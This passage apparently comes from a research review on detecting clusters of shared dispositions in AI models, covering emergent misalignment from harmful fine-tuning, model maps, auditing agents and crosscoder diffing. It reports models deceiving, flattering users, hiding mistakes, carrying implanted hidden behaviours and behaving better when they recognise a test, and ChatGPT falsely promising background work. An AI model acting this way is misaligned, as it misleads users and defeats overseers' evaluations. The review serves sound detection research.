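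Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to make the same harmful data lead to a different result. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one that had learned the training data better was also better aligned. On a set of 24 questions, the largest difference in alignment within such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On sets of more than 200 questions, it shrank to about 2 to 5 points, so most of the original difference was probably noise.

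This suggests that runs with the same parent and data would usually end up about equally misaligned, unlike McCoy's BERT models, whose scores on the harder test varied widely. But the study tested this with only one model and one dataset, and it compared average scores, which could hide differences on individual questions. The researchers also could not tell whether the runs had found the same solution or different solutions that scored alike.

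Developers do not normally fine-tune models on thousands of harmful answers, so accidental convergence should be much rarer than in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Bad data from early in post-training may therefore leave little visible misbehaviour at release, but the same data near the end could put the model in a cluster.

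## The view that apparent clusters are noise or points on a continuum

On the sceptical view, there may be no real clusters to explain by chance, developers' choices or convergence on a common character. Models may behave too erratically to have dispositions. If they do have them, they may differ only in degree, so that any line between a group and the rest is arbitrary. Models with the same score on a test may also have little else in common.

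### Errors that change from one try to the next

If three models each hide a mistake, a tester might conclude that they share a disposition. But perhaps each would have admitted the mistake on another try. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error changes in this way. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

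error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a model writes code for the same task 30 times, and the code passes a certain test 24 times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8. Bias² is 0.2² = 0.04, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the error-incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16), or 80%. A model that fails all 30 times has an error-incoherence of zero, because its score never varies.

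Hägele and colleagues gave each model every question at least 30 times without retraining it, so their results measure how consistent a model is with itself. Statisticians usually estimate variance by retraining a model many times, which would instead measure differences between seeds. The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's small reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about safety topics such as self-preservation.

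On all of these tasks, the models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared short and long answers to the same question. The longer ones were about as accurate but less consistent. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently on nearly every try. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. This work dates from the summer of 2025, and newer models may differ.

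The forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* pointed out that a long argument can often make more answers look plausible than a short one, so the pattern could come from the questions and not the models. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM complained that a model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent under the paper's measure if its bias is even smaller, and that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In a reply, the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead.

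Error-incoherence poses a further problem for anyone looking for clusters, because any rare behaviour scores high on it, however stable the behaviour's rate. Suppose a model hides its mistakes with probability p, and the right score is 0. The error is p, bias² is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that hides 3% of its mistakes therefore scores 97%, and one that hides 1% scores 99%.

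The results do show that one answer is poor evidence of a disposition, but collecting more answers remedies this. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, the variance fell in proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same.

### Differences that survive repetition

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tested whether models differ in stable ways once the noise is accounted for. They asked ten models with public weights to rate words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, how funny or how masculine a word is. There were about 107,000 words, and each model rated each word five times on every scale, which gave 74.9 million usable ratings. The researchers split each rating into five parts:

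y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

Here μ is the overall average rating, τ is how far models generally rate the word above or below that average, β is how far one model rates all words above or below the other models, ι is that model's remaining deviation on that word, and ε is the noise between repeats. Suppose the average rating on a seven-point scale is 4, models generally rate "nurse" 2 points lower, and one model rates everything half a point higher than the others. That model should rate "nurse" 4 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If its five ratings average 1.5, ι is about −1.

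These peculiar views accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average. The share ranged from 4.8% for ratings of whether a word is positive or negative to 34.0% for ratings of its association with men or women. In simulated data without any peculiar views, the same analysis gave at most 0.033%. Agreement between the models accounted for 32.1%, which leaves about half for general rating habits and noise.

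Kriegmair and Wulff also found that a model's peculiarities on 13 scales helped predict its peculiarities on the remaining scale. The model's own peculiarities explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variation as those of other models did on average.

This is good evidence against the claim that differences between models are only noise. It is weaker evidence about dispositions, because rating words is very different from hiding a mistake, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the ratings predict other behaviour. They also repeated each question in the same words, although earlier studies they cite found that models' scores on personality tests change substantially with the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the type of scale.

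The comparison also does not show that models form groups. A sceptic could accept that each of the ten models has its own character and still deny that any of them belong together. The sample included two Qwen models and two from OpenAI, but the comparison averaged over all the other models, so it could not show whether models from the same company were alike.

### One hump or two

Even if dispositions are stable, models may differ in them only by degree. Suppose a hundred small accidents of training each have an even chance of adding 0.2 percentage points to the rate at which a model hides its mistakes. The average rate is then 10%, and about 95% of models fall between 8% and 12%. Few models have nearly all the accidents or nearly none, so a chart of the rates has a single smooth hump. A model at 13% is unusual, but there is no gap between it and the rest.

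A second hump can appear when the effect of one cause depends on another. Suppose a certain reward and a certain kind of training example are each present in 30% of models, independently of each other. Neither has any effect alone, but together they add 10 percentage points to a model's rate of the behaviour. About 9% of models have both, and their rates centre on 20%, while those of other models centre on 10%, with almost no models at 15%. A single large cause can also produce a second hump, as can a threshold like the one in the earlier example of accidents in training, if behaviour changes sharply once a model crosses it.

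A tester can compare the two possibilities by fitting one bell curve to the models' rates, and then a mixture of two:

f(x) = w · N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + (1 − w) · N(x; μ₂, σ₂)

Here N is a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, and w is the share of models in the first group. The mixture has five unknowns and the single curve has two, so the mixture will always fit at least as well. A common way to correct for this is the Bayesian information criterion:

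BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

where k is the number of unknowns, n the number of models and L the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. The lower value wins. With 100 models, the three extra unknowns cost 3 × ln 100, or about 13.8, so the mixture must raise ln L by more than 6.9 to be worth using.

The mixture can fit better even when there is only one group. Rates cannot fall below zero, so the rates of a rare behaviour often form a lopsided hump with a long tail on the right, and two bell curves will fit this shape better than one. The tester should therefore also check for more than one peak. Hartigan's dip test, which does not assume that the hump is bell-shaped, finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest difference between their cumulative curves.

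Failing to find a second peak with the dip test is weak evidence for a continuum. The test is poor at finding small groups. If three models in 100 share an unusual disposition, moving only 3% of the data removes the second peak, so the test will usually miss them however far they are from the rest. It can also miss large groups that overlap, because two equally common bell curves of the same width produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

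Noise can hide groups as well as create them. If a tester gives each model only 30 tries, the measured rates of models with a true rate of 10% have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, which would blur the humps at 10% and 20% into one. With 1,000 tries, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point and the humps separate.

### Groups made by a cut-off

A tester who sees the scores before choosing a cut-off can find a group in any continuum. Suppose the scores of 100 models form a single bell curve, and the tester calls the ten highest a cluster. On average, those ten will be about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the other 90 about 0.2 below it. A statistical test on the same scores will show a very large difference between the groups, but the tester created that difference by choosing the cut-off. Most of the tiers that Yang and Park sorted their 278 models into are divisions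 of this kind.

One safeguard is to choose the cut-off before seeing the data, and another is to try many cut-offs and check whether the result changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) used the second when ranking eight models by how easily fine-tuning misaligned them. It tried 15 combinations of two cut-offs, one for whether an answer made sense and one for whether it was misaligned. The ranking hardly changed, and only models with similar scores swapped places. This supports the ranking, but a stable order does not show that the models form groups.

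### The same score with different behaviour

Even a real gap in the scores could be misleading, because models that behave differently can get similar scores. Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to examine behaviour in more detail than a single score allows. They fine-tuned eight models with public weights on each of 13 harmful datasets, producing 104 models. They tested these on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

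For each fine-tuned model, the researchers left out test items on the subject of its training data. Two AI judges scored the answers. Some behaviours were already common before fine-tuning, so the benchmark measures each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the rate of the behaviour. A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, and so does a rise from 0% to 50%. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the models on good answers, mostly to the same prompts. The average shift was then −0.02, compared with 0.23 for the harmful datasets, so the harmful answers caused most of the change.

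The table shows four models with similar averages across the 13 datasets.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |

The two Gemma models shifted more towards deception and the two Qwen models more towards sycophancy, which suggests a division by company. Two models from each company are too few to be sure. A tester who saw only the averages might treat all four as one group.

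The researchers also gave all 104 fine-tuned models the eight questions from Betley's original work on emergent misalignment, which produce a single misalignment rate. That rate correlated at 0.84 with the size of a model's average shift, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with the same rate, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with only 0.07 from differences between random samples of the test items. Deception differed most in many of these pairs.

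Training could also change a model without raising its rate above zero. Models trained on insecure code and models trained on wrong mathematics both averaged 0.00 on Betley's questions, but the insecure code had raised discrimination by 0.18 and the wrong mathematics had raised deception by 0.31. Models with the highest rates had more similar profiles, perhaps because they had less room to differ.

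These results are a strong argument against defining a cluster by one score. They do not show that the profiles are stable, because Domingues and colleagues made each fine-tuned model with only one seed. Some of the differences might disappear or reverse in a second run. Lost ability could also explain part of the result for Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, which scored 6.7 points lower on capability tests after fine-tuning.

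The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly objects that the error-incoherence measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

#### More of the same, or a different kind?

The benchmark also gives the sceptic some evidence for a continuum. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile and looked for patterns in what remained. A single direction, along which all eight behaviours rose together, accounted for 77.5% of the variation. They summarised the full pattern as an effective number of dimensions:

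d = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along each direction. If eight behaviours varied independently and equally, d would be 8, and if they always moved together it would be 1. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when the researchers shuffled the labels on the behaviours. So most of the remaining differences were in how much a model had changed, with deception and help with weapons varying more independently than the rest.

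However, subtracting the averages also removed any differences in kind that the datasets had caused, so this analysis does not show that all harmful fine-tuning produces different amounts of the same character.

Eight models are also too few to show whether the distribution of susceptibility has one peak or several. The average shifts were 0.565, 0.306, four values between 0.197 and 0.236, then 0.079 and 0.001. The middle four could be a cluster or the densest part of a continuum. Qwen3.8-27B, with the shift of 0.001, looks immune, but this may be an artefact. The fine-tuning add-on reached the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers, so the training may have had little chance to change its behaviour.

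### What would persuade a sceptic

A sceptic should take a cluster seriously if the same models keep appearing together. A tester could check this by recording the cluster's members and the dividing line after one set of questions, then repeating the whole procedure with different questions. If ten models out of 100 formed the group each time, chance alone would put about one model in both groups.

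Even a large overlap would show only that the models differ in a stable way, not that they form a separate group. If the scores form a smooth continuum and correlate at 0.9 between the two rounds, about seven of the top ten will return anyway. On a continuum, models near the cutoff will often cross it between rounds. A real cluster should have few models near the cutoff, so its membership should hardly change, and the gap should reappear on questions that weren't used to find it.

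Juneja and colleagues' BERT models partly meet this standard. All 12 models in the smaller group did badly on a test that was not used to form the groups, but no clear gap separated their scores from those of the larger group.

Repeating the test on another day matters most for commercial products. A model with public weights stays the same, but a company can change the filters and instructions around its model without changing the name. OpenAI did so when it told Codex not to mention goblins. If a group disappears when the test is repeated, its models may have shared a temporary setting.

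Rewording the questions shows whether the group depends on a particular phrase. EMERGE allows for reworded prompts, but Domingues and colleagues have deferred that test. The new wording has to keep the situation the same, because a real disposition may appear only in certain circumstances. For example, Nief and colleagues' Qwen model showed its preference for wolves after one opening instruction and hardly ever after another. A sceptic who treated that change of instruction as rewording would have dismissed a real disposition.

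## Whether behavioural tests can find a cluster nobody was looking for

A sceptic can check a group of models that someone has already picked out, but finding the group is harder. Most of the researchers discussed so far knew which behaviour they were looking for. OpenAI learned of its goblins because users complained and a researcher happened to notice the word. A tester with no behaviour in mind can ask every model many questions, map the models so that those with similar answers are close together, and look for groups on the map.

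### From answers to a map

The best-developed way to draw such a map is the data kernel perspective space. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, describe it in steps:

1. Choose m questions and put each one to every model r times.
2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers with an embedding model, as the Hivemind studies did.
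3. For each model, average the r lists for each question. The averages form a table with one row per question. For model i, this table is an estimate of μᵢ, the table that endless repetition would give.
4. Calculate the distance between every two models:

d(i, j) = (1/√m) · ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖

5. Place the models as points in a few dimensions, so that the distances between the points match these distances as closely as possible.

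The double bars in step 4 mean that the tester subtracts one table from the other, squares every entry, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Dividing by √m keeps the distances comparable when the number of questions changes. In step 5, the researchers square the distances, subtract the average of each row and column, add back the overall average and multiply by −½. The directions in which the resulting table varies most (its leading eigenvectors) become the axes of the map.

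Take four imaginary models and two questions from the earlier table of six. A real embedding model produces hundreds of numbers per answer, but suppose that each answer here counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each model answers each question ten times, and the averages are:

| Model | Praises a weak poem? | Leaves its own mistake unmentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| X | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.1 |
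| Z | 0.9 | 0.3 |

X and Y differ by 0.7 on the first question and 0.1 on the second, so

d(X, Y) = (1/√2) · √(0.7² + 0.1²) = 0.50

W and X are 0.10 apart, Y and Z are 0.14 apart, and the other pairs are 0.50 to 0.58 apart. A two-dimensional map reproduces these distances exactly. On a one-dimensional map, W is at −0.30, X at −0.23, Y at 0.26 and Z at 0.27. This map keeps 96% of the variation and shows the two groups clearly, but Y and Z nearly coincide, although Z left its mistake unmentioned three times as often as Y. Reducing the number of dimensions keeps the largest differences between models, so it can hide a smaller difference that matters.

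Ten tries are also too few. Two copies of the same model, each with a true rate of 10% on both questions, would typically be about 0.13 apart by chance, which is farther than W is from X. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and for a fixed set of questions, the error in the map shrinks to zero if the number of repeats grows faster than the square of the number of models. They tested this on variants of a small Gemma model with two questions. The error was 0.013 with 8 models and about 300 answers per question, and 0.007 with 32 models and about 13,800 answers per question.

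That is impractical for most testers, so most applications use one answer per question and rely on asking many questions. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, had already shown that the map settles into a stable arrangement as the numbers of questions and repeats increase, provided the answers are not too variable for the number of repeats. Some testers instead switch off the randomness in the models' answers. This makes the map repeatable, but a model that normally fails to mention its mistakes 3% of the time may then never do so.

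### What researchers have predicted from the maps

In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) used a model's position to predict a property they had not measured directly. This requires labelled models, for which the tester already knows that property.

In their first experiment, the researchers made 550 versions of Meta's Llama 2, each with a sentence about the statistician Ronald Fisher added to every prompt. Half the sentences praised his statistics and half described his support for eugenics. The researchers mapped the versions by their answers to 100 questions about Fisher. They then predicted how often each version would answer yes to a further question, whether Fisher was great, by using the rate of the nearest labelled version on the map. Asking more questions improved the predictions regardless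 of how many versions were labelled, but labelling more versions helped little when there were few questions.

The second experiment used 50 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, half of which were trained on data that included some questions and answers about politics. The task was to identify that half. Ten political questions worked about as well as 50 questions on unrelated topics.

The third came closest to measuring dispositions in models that other people had made. It covered 58 base, fine-tuned and merged models (merged models combine the weights of several others). The researchers predicted how toxic and how biased each model's writing was, using labels for the other 57. With enough questions, the nearest model on the map gave a better prediction than the average of the model's immediate relatives in the family tree.

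All of these predictions concern traits that somebody had already thought to measure. A tester can still draw the map without labels and look for groups, but can only find a group that is visible on the map, and then has to work out what its members have in common.

### How a broad set of questions hides a narrow habit

Suppose two models answer 99 questions identically and differ by 1 on the hundredth. The distance between them is

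d = (1/√100) · √(1²) = 0.1

The two 2024 papers divide by m instead of √m, which would give 0.01. That shrinks every distance by the same factor, so the shape of the map stays the same.

A distance of 0.1 might be noticeable if the models were otherwise identical, but they never are. The table shows how far apart the models would be if any two ordinarily differed by 0.3 on every question, and a few also had an odd habit that added up to a difference of 1 on a single question.

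| Questions asked, one of which reveals the habit | Two ordinary models | An ordinary model and one with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With 100 questions, the models with the habit would be about as far from one another as from the other models. Reducing the map to a few dimensions makes them even harder to find. If three models in 100 have the habit, it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the answers, so the reduction will probably remove it.

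Asking more questions of the same kind does not help. If one question in a hundred reveals the habit, a set of 1,000 will contain about ten that do, and the habit will account for the same small share of the distance between models. The embedding can weaken the signal further because it summarises the whole answer, so a single mention of a goblin in a long reply about tax may hardly change it.

### Finding or writing better questions

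One remedy is to keep only the questions that separate models. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, break down the squared difference between two models' answers to a question q as

d²(q; i, j) = Σ αₗ(q) · φₗ(i, j)

Each term in the sum stands for one kind of difference between models. The weight αₗ(q) is how strongly question q brings out that difference, and φₗ(i, j) is how much models i and j differ in that way. If a share ρ of all questions has zero weight for some difference, m questions picked at random will all miss it with probability ρᵐ. If one question in 100 reveals the difference, 100 random questions will all miss it 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 to reduce that to 5%.

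The researchers estimate the weights from a table of squared differences, with a row for every question and a column for every pair of models. The strongest pattern in the table gives each question a weight, and they keep the questions with high weights.

They tried this on three populations:

- 100 fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, half of which had seen political material.
- 100 versions of Mistral Small, half of which had one extra sentence in their instructions, telling them to prefer natural and time-tested approaches when giving advice.
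- 120 versions of another Mistral model, some of which could look things up in a fictional company's restricted documents.

With 80 labelled models in each case, the chosen questions identified the remaining models more accurately than random questions did. For the company documents, ten chosen questions brought the error close to zero, while about twenty rejected questions left it above 10%. However, the chosen questions only weakly matched those the researchers had designed to be revealing, with agreement of 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete.

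The hidden sentence about natural approaches is a good stand-in for a narrow disposition, and the weights depend only on the differences between answers, not on the labels. But half the models had the sentence, which makes the trait easier to find. In a population of 100 split evenly, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs of models differ in the trait, so a question that reveals it stands out. If only three models have the trait, 291 pairs differ, and the strongest pattern in the table will probably come from some other difference. A tester looking for small clusters could instead rank questions by how far the few most unusual answers are from the rest. Among thousands of questions, some will have a few strange answers by chance, so the tester would need to check that the same models also stand out on other questions.

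No selection method can help if none of the questions relates to the habit. An automated auditor, an AI agent that questions a model and follows up on odd answers, gets around this by writing new questions. *AuditBench* (2026) tests such agents on 56 models, each deliberately trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from sample conversations. Difficulty also depended on how the models were trained to resist auditing. It is unclear which of these models, if any, resembles one that picked up a habit by accident.

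The agents may also find odd behaviour that the underlying model had before anyone implanted anything. This complicates the benchmark's scoring, but finding such behaviour is necessary for detecting clusters nobody foresaw.

An auditor examines one model at a time, so it gets several chances to find a habit that several models share. If it has a 30% chance of finding the habit in any one model, and its attempts are independent, it has a 66% chance of finding it in at least one of three. The tester can then ask the whole population the question that revealed the habit, on its own instead of alongside 99 others.

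### Grouping questions by who fails them

Another way to avoid hiding a narrow habit is to keep the questions separate and group them instead of the models. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Memes in LLMs*, tested 28 models from 11 providers on mathematics, general knowledge and factual questions. They ran some models both with and without an instruction to reason step by step, which gave 53 sets of results. Each question had a row of 53 ones and zeros for right and wrong answers. A clustering algorithm grouped questions with similar rows, measuring similarity as the share of places in which two rows match.

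One group contained seven questions that GPT-family models consistently failed and most other models answered correctly. Nobody had written these questions to test GPT models, and overall accuracy scores would not have shown the pattern. Every model failed the questions in another group when used without step-by-step reasoning, while stronger reasoning modes succeeded. This method has no fixed limit on the size of a group, unlike the outlier rule in Zhang and colleagues' study of specifications.

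The method can still miss small clusters because of how it measures similarity. Suppose only three of the 53 results are wrong on a question. Its row matches that of a question everyone got right in 50 of 53 places, a similarity of 0.94. Unless the threshold for linking questions is above 0.94, the algorithm will link the revealing question to the easy ones. It would be better to count only failures, by taking the models that fail at least one of two questions and calculating the share that fail both. This share is 1 if the same three models fail both questions, and 0 if three different models fail each.

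The seven questions measure capability, since a wrong answer in mathematics is not a disposition. But the same procedure would work if a score of 1 meant that a model had admitted its mistake or mentioned a goblin. It would need enough models and several questions that bring out the habit, because a single question cannot form a group. When Peng and colleagues repeated their analysis on random subsets of the results, most measures became highly stable at about 30 to 40 of the 53 models.

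### Disposition or ancestry

The GPT models that failed together also came from one company. If every group on a map is a family of related models, the map may add little to a list of where each model came from.

The largest maps do mostly show families. Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, compared 1,018 models without asking them any questions. They took 10,000 passages of up to about 1,000 characters and calculated the logarithm of the probability that each model gives to each passage. They then subtracted each model's average and each passage's average, which left a list of 10,000 numbers, qᵢ, for every model. Distances between these lists approximate a standard measure of how much two models' probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

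KL(i, j) ≈ ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖² / 2N

where N is the number of passages. Models of the same type sat together on the resulting map. Of the ten models nearest to Meta's Llama 3 8B, nine have Llama 3 in their names. Peng and colleagues found something similar when they mapped 4,479 public models by the kinds of questions they got right. Families tended to form groups, and within one Qwen family, models separated by training method.

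The ten models nearest to CodeGemma, a programming model from Google's Gemma family, are all programming models from other families. They are much less similar to CodeGemma than the Llama models are to one another, but a shared speciality evidently brings models closer to CodeGemma than shared ancestry does.

Better evidence comes from predictions that do not use a model's relatives. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) used a map to predict models' benchmark scores after leaving out everything from the same family. With 16 law questions, the predictions were off by an average of 5.1 points out of 100, compared with 9.3 for guessing the other models' average score and 9.6 for marking the 16 answers. In mathematics, the map did no better than marking the answers (average errors of 8.2 and 7.9 points). So position on a map can carry information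 about unrelated models, at least about their capabilities.

The best evidence on dispositions comes from the study of 58 models, in which a model's neighbours on the map predicted its toxicity and bias better than its relatives did. However, the researchers drew the map from the same collections of prompts they used to score toxicity and bias, so they already knew which dispositions to test for. The result is encouraging for targeted questions but provides little evidence about a broad set.

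A tester could partly separate the two by subtracting each family's average answers from its members' answers and mapping what remains. Any group that still appears is not just a family. But the subtraction would also remove any habit that a whole family shares, such as the one that appeared in several of OpenAI's releases, so the tester would need to examine the maps from before and after the subtraction.

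The probability map also requires the probability of every token, which companies often do not provide for their commercial models. Because the map measures how well a model predicts other people's writing, it might miss a habit that appears only in the model's own replies. Oyama and colleagues needed 42 dimensions to keep 90% of the variation in the data, far more than a picture can show.

Testing models through online services can also produce false groups. *KBF* (2026), a paper on checking which model a service actually uses, cites a study by Bruckner that compared copies of the same model at different providers. In 10 of 34 pairs, the copies were farther apart than different models were. A group on a map might therefore reflect a provider's settings. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a way to detect changes in a service with few tokens, using prompts whose answers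 are very sensitive to small changes in the model. This method can show that a model has changed between two rounds of testing, but not which of its habits are different.

### What real conversations can reveal

Every map depends on the questions someone thought to ask. Companies also have a much larger set of questions, written by their users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for faults that nobody had specified in advance, using only conversations where the user's settings allowed it. Reasoning models looked for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened and judged whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain it. Models then grouped the faults to find common patterns.

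Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's specification. Some of the faults would be hard to find with a fixed list of questions:

- A user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran it and lost data.
- ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do. The user waited for hours before it admitted this.
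- In eight replies in a row, ChatGPT ended by asking the same question about whether to continue. One such question would have been harmless.

A test that ends after one answer would miss all three, because the evidence comes from later events or from repetition. Real conversations also include situations a tester would not imagine, at the rate they normally occur.

The method is weaker for faults that users do not mind or do not notice. Flattery may improve a user's mood, and a user who never learns of a mistake has no reason to be annoyed by it. Even when faults do upset people, selecting conversations in which the user's mood worsens could miss most of them. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and those were twice as likely as the others to contain a fault, they would contain only about 10% of all the faults. The models did flag some problems that users seemed to have missed, but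 only in conversations already selected for worsening mood.

The most relevant result for clusters is a comparison of three releases. Using only the conversations, the models detected that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone and made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These differences were already known from public feedback and internal tests, so the comparison is a reasonable check on the method but doesn't show that it can find a group nobody suspected.

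Comparing models this way is also less controlled than asking them all the same questions. One model's users may make different requests than another's, so a difference between users can look like a difference between models. Replaying a sample of real requests through many models would solve this problem, but it would lose much of what makes real conversations valuable, because the users' later reactions were to a different model's answers. A company also cannot read its competitors' conversations, so a cluster that spans several companies could go unnoticed even if each of them ran such a review.

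### Models that recognise a test

Another objection to any method that relies on test questions is that a model may behave better than usual if it can tell it is being tested. The tester will then map its test behaviour instead of its ordinary behaviour.

The effect could be large enough to hide a cluster. Suppose its members leave mistakes unmentioned in 10% of ordinary conversations, compared with 2% for other models. If they recognise 90% of test questions and behave like other models on those, their measured rate is

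0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

Even with 1,000 tries per model, a tester would struggle to tell 2.8% from 2%. The models that are best at recognising tests could also form a misleading group if they all give unusually careful answers. They would share an ability to recognise tests, which the tester might mistake for a shared disposition.

Service operators can cheat in a similar way. *KBF* notes that an operator could recognise a fixed set of questions and send them to the genuine model, while a different model answers ordinary customers. Changing the questions regularly makes this harder.

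The objection matters more for some behaviours than for others. A model whose training punished deception might well deceive less when a situation resembles its training or a test. Training at first rewarded goblins, so it gave the model no similar incentive to avoid them. Many unforeseen habits are probably more like the goblins, since developers cannot punish habits they have not noticed. For these habits, the lack of a question that brings them out is a bigger problem than the model recognising a test.

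A model can also behave differently in a test without recognising that it is being tested. Nief and colleagues' Qwen model mentioned wolves more or less often depending on the opening instruction, although it had no reason to hide them. Testers should therefore ask a question in different settings even when concealment seems unlikely.

Testers can do this by writing each question in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like an ordinary request, modelled on real conversations. The difference between a model's two rates can then be a separate entry in its behaviour profile. In the example above, the rates would differ by several points for members of the cluster and hardly at all for other models, provided the ordinary-looking version is convincing. If it is not, both versions will produce the same reassuring results, and the tester would need evidence from inside the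 models to learn that those results are misleading.

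## Whether looking inside models finds clusters that behavioural tests miss

A model with an odd habit will give ordinary-looking answers if it recognises the test questions or if none of them brings out the habit. Its internal activity might still differ from that of other models. Researchers can find many such differences, but they mostly compare two models at a time, often ones they trained to differ. It is less clear whether internal evidence can reveal a shared disposition before anyone notices it in the models' answers.

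### Breaking activity into features

Model diffing means searching for the differences between two or more models without deciding in advance what to look for. Many versions of it use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. It describes a model's activity at one point in a text as a sum of features:

x ≈ Σ fᵢ · dᵢ

Here x is the list of numbers that records the activity, dᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Models seem to represent more concepts than x has numbers, so the autoencoder also has more features than x has numbers. It can therefore often describe the same activity in several ways, and training favours the one that uses the fewest features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together give x as 3 · (1, 0) + 4 · (0, 1), but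 the third alone gives it as 5 · (0.6, 0.8).

A second model may represent the same concept in a different direction, so an autoencoder for one model is little use for another. A crosscoder gets around this by learning one set of features for both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If only model A uses a feature, its direction should be long in A and short in B. The usual measure of this is

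R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

Lengths of 3 and 1 give 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and 1 means it belongs to A alone. Ordinary crosscoders rarely give a value of 1, because a feature that helps describe both models reduces the training error more than a feature that helps describe only one.

That is a drawback for anyone looking for unusual dispositions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore describes a design that reserves some features for each model and lets both models share the rest. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design usually found more of the 102 than ordinary crosscoders, but it raised more false alarms. The reserved features exist no matter how similar the two models are, so their presence alone is not evidence of a difference.

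The researchers then compared publicly released models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Qwen and the DeepSeek model each had a feature for following the Chinese Communist Party line. Llama had one for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with the Party feature switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off.

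Qwen and the DeepSeek model form a cluster of two, probably because DeepSeek built its model on a version of Qwen3 8B. Nobody had set up the crosscoder to search for political content, so this is good evidence that the method can find unforeseen differences. But a tester who asked these models about Chinese politics could also have seen the disposition in their answers.

Crosscoders may also help to compare the dispositions of models from different companies, which is difficult with individual parts such as the attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir traced. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and translated it into Qwen through the shared features. The translated direction made Qwen flatter users in much the same way.

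### Doing the same job from the answers alone

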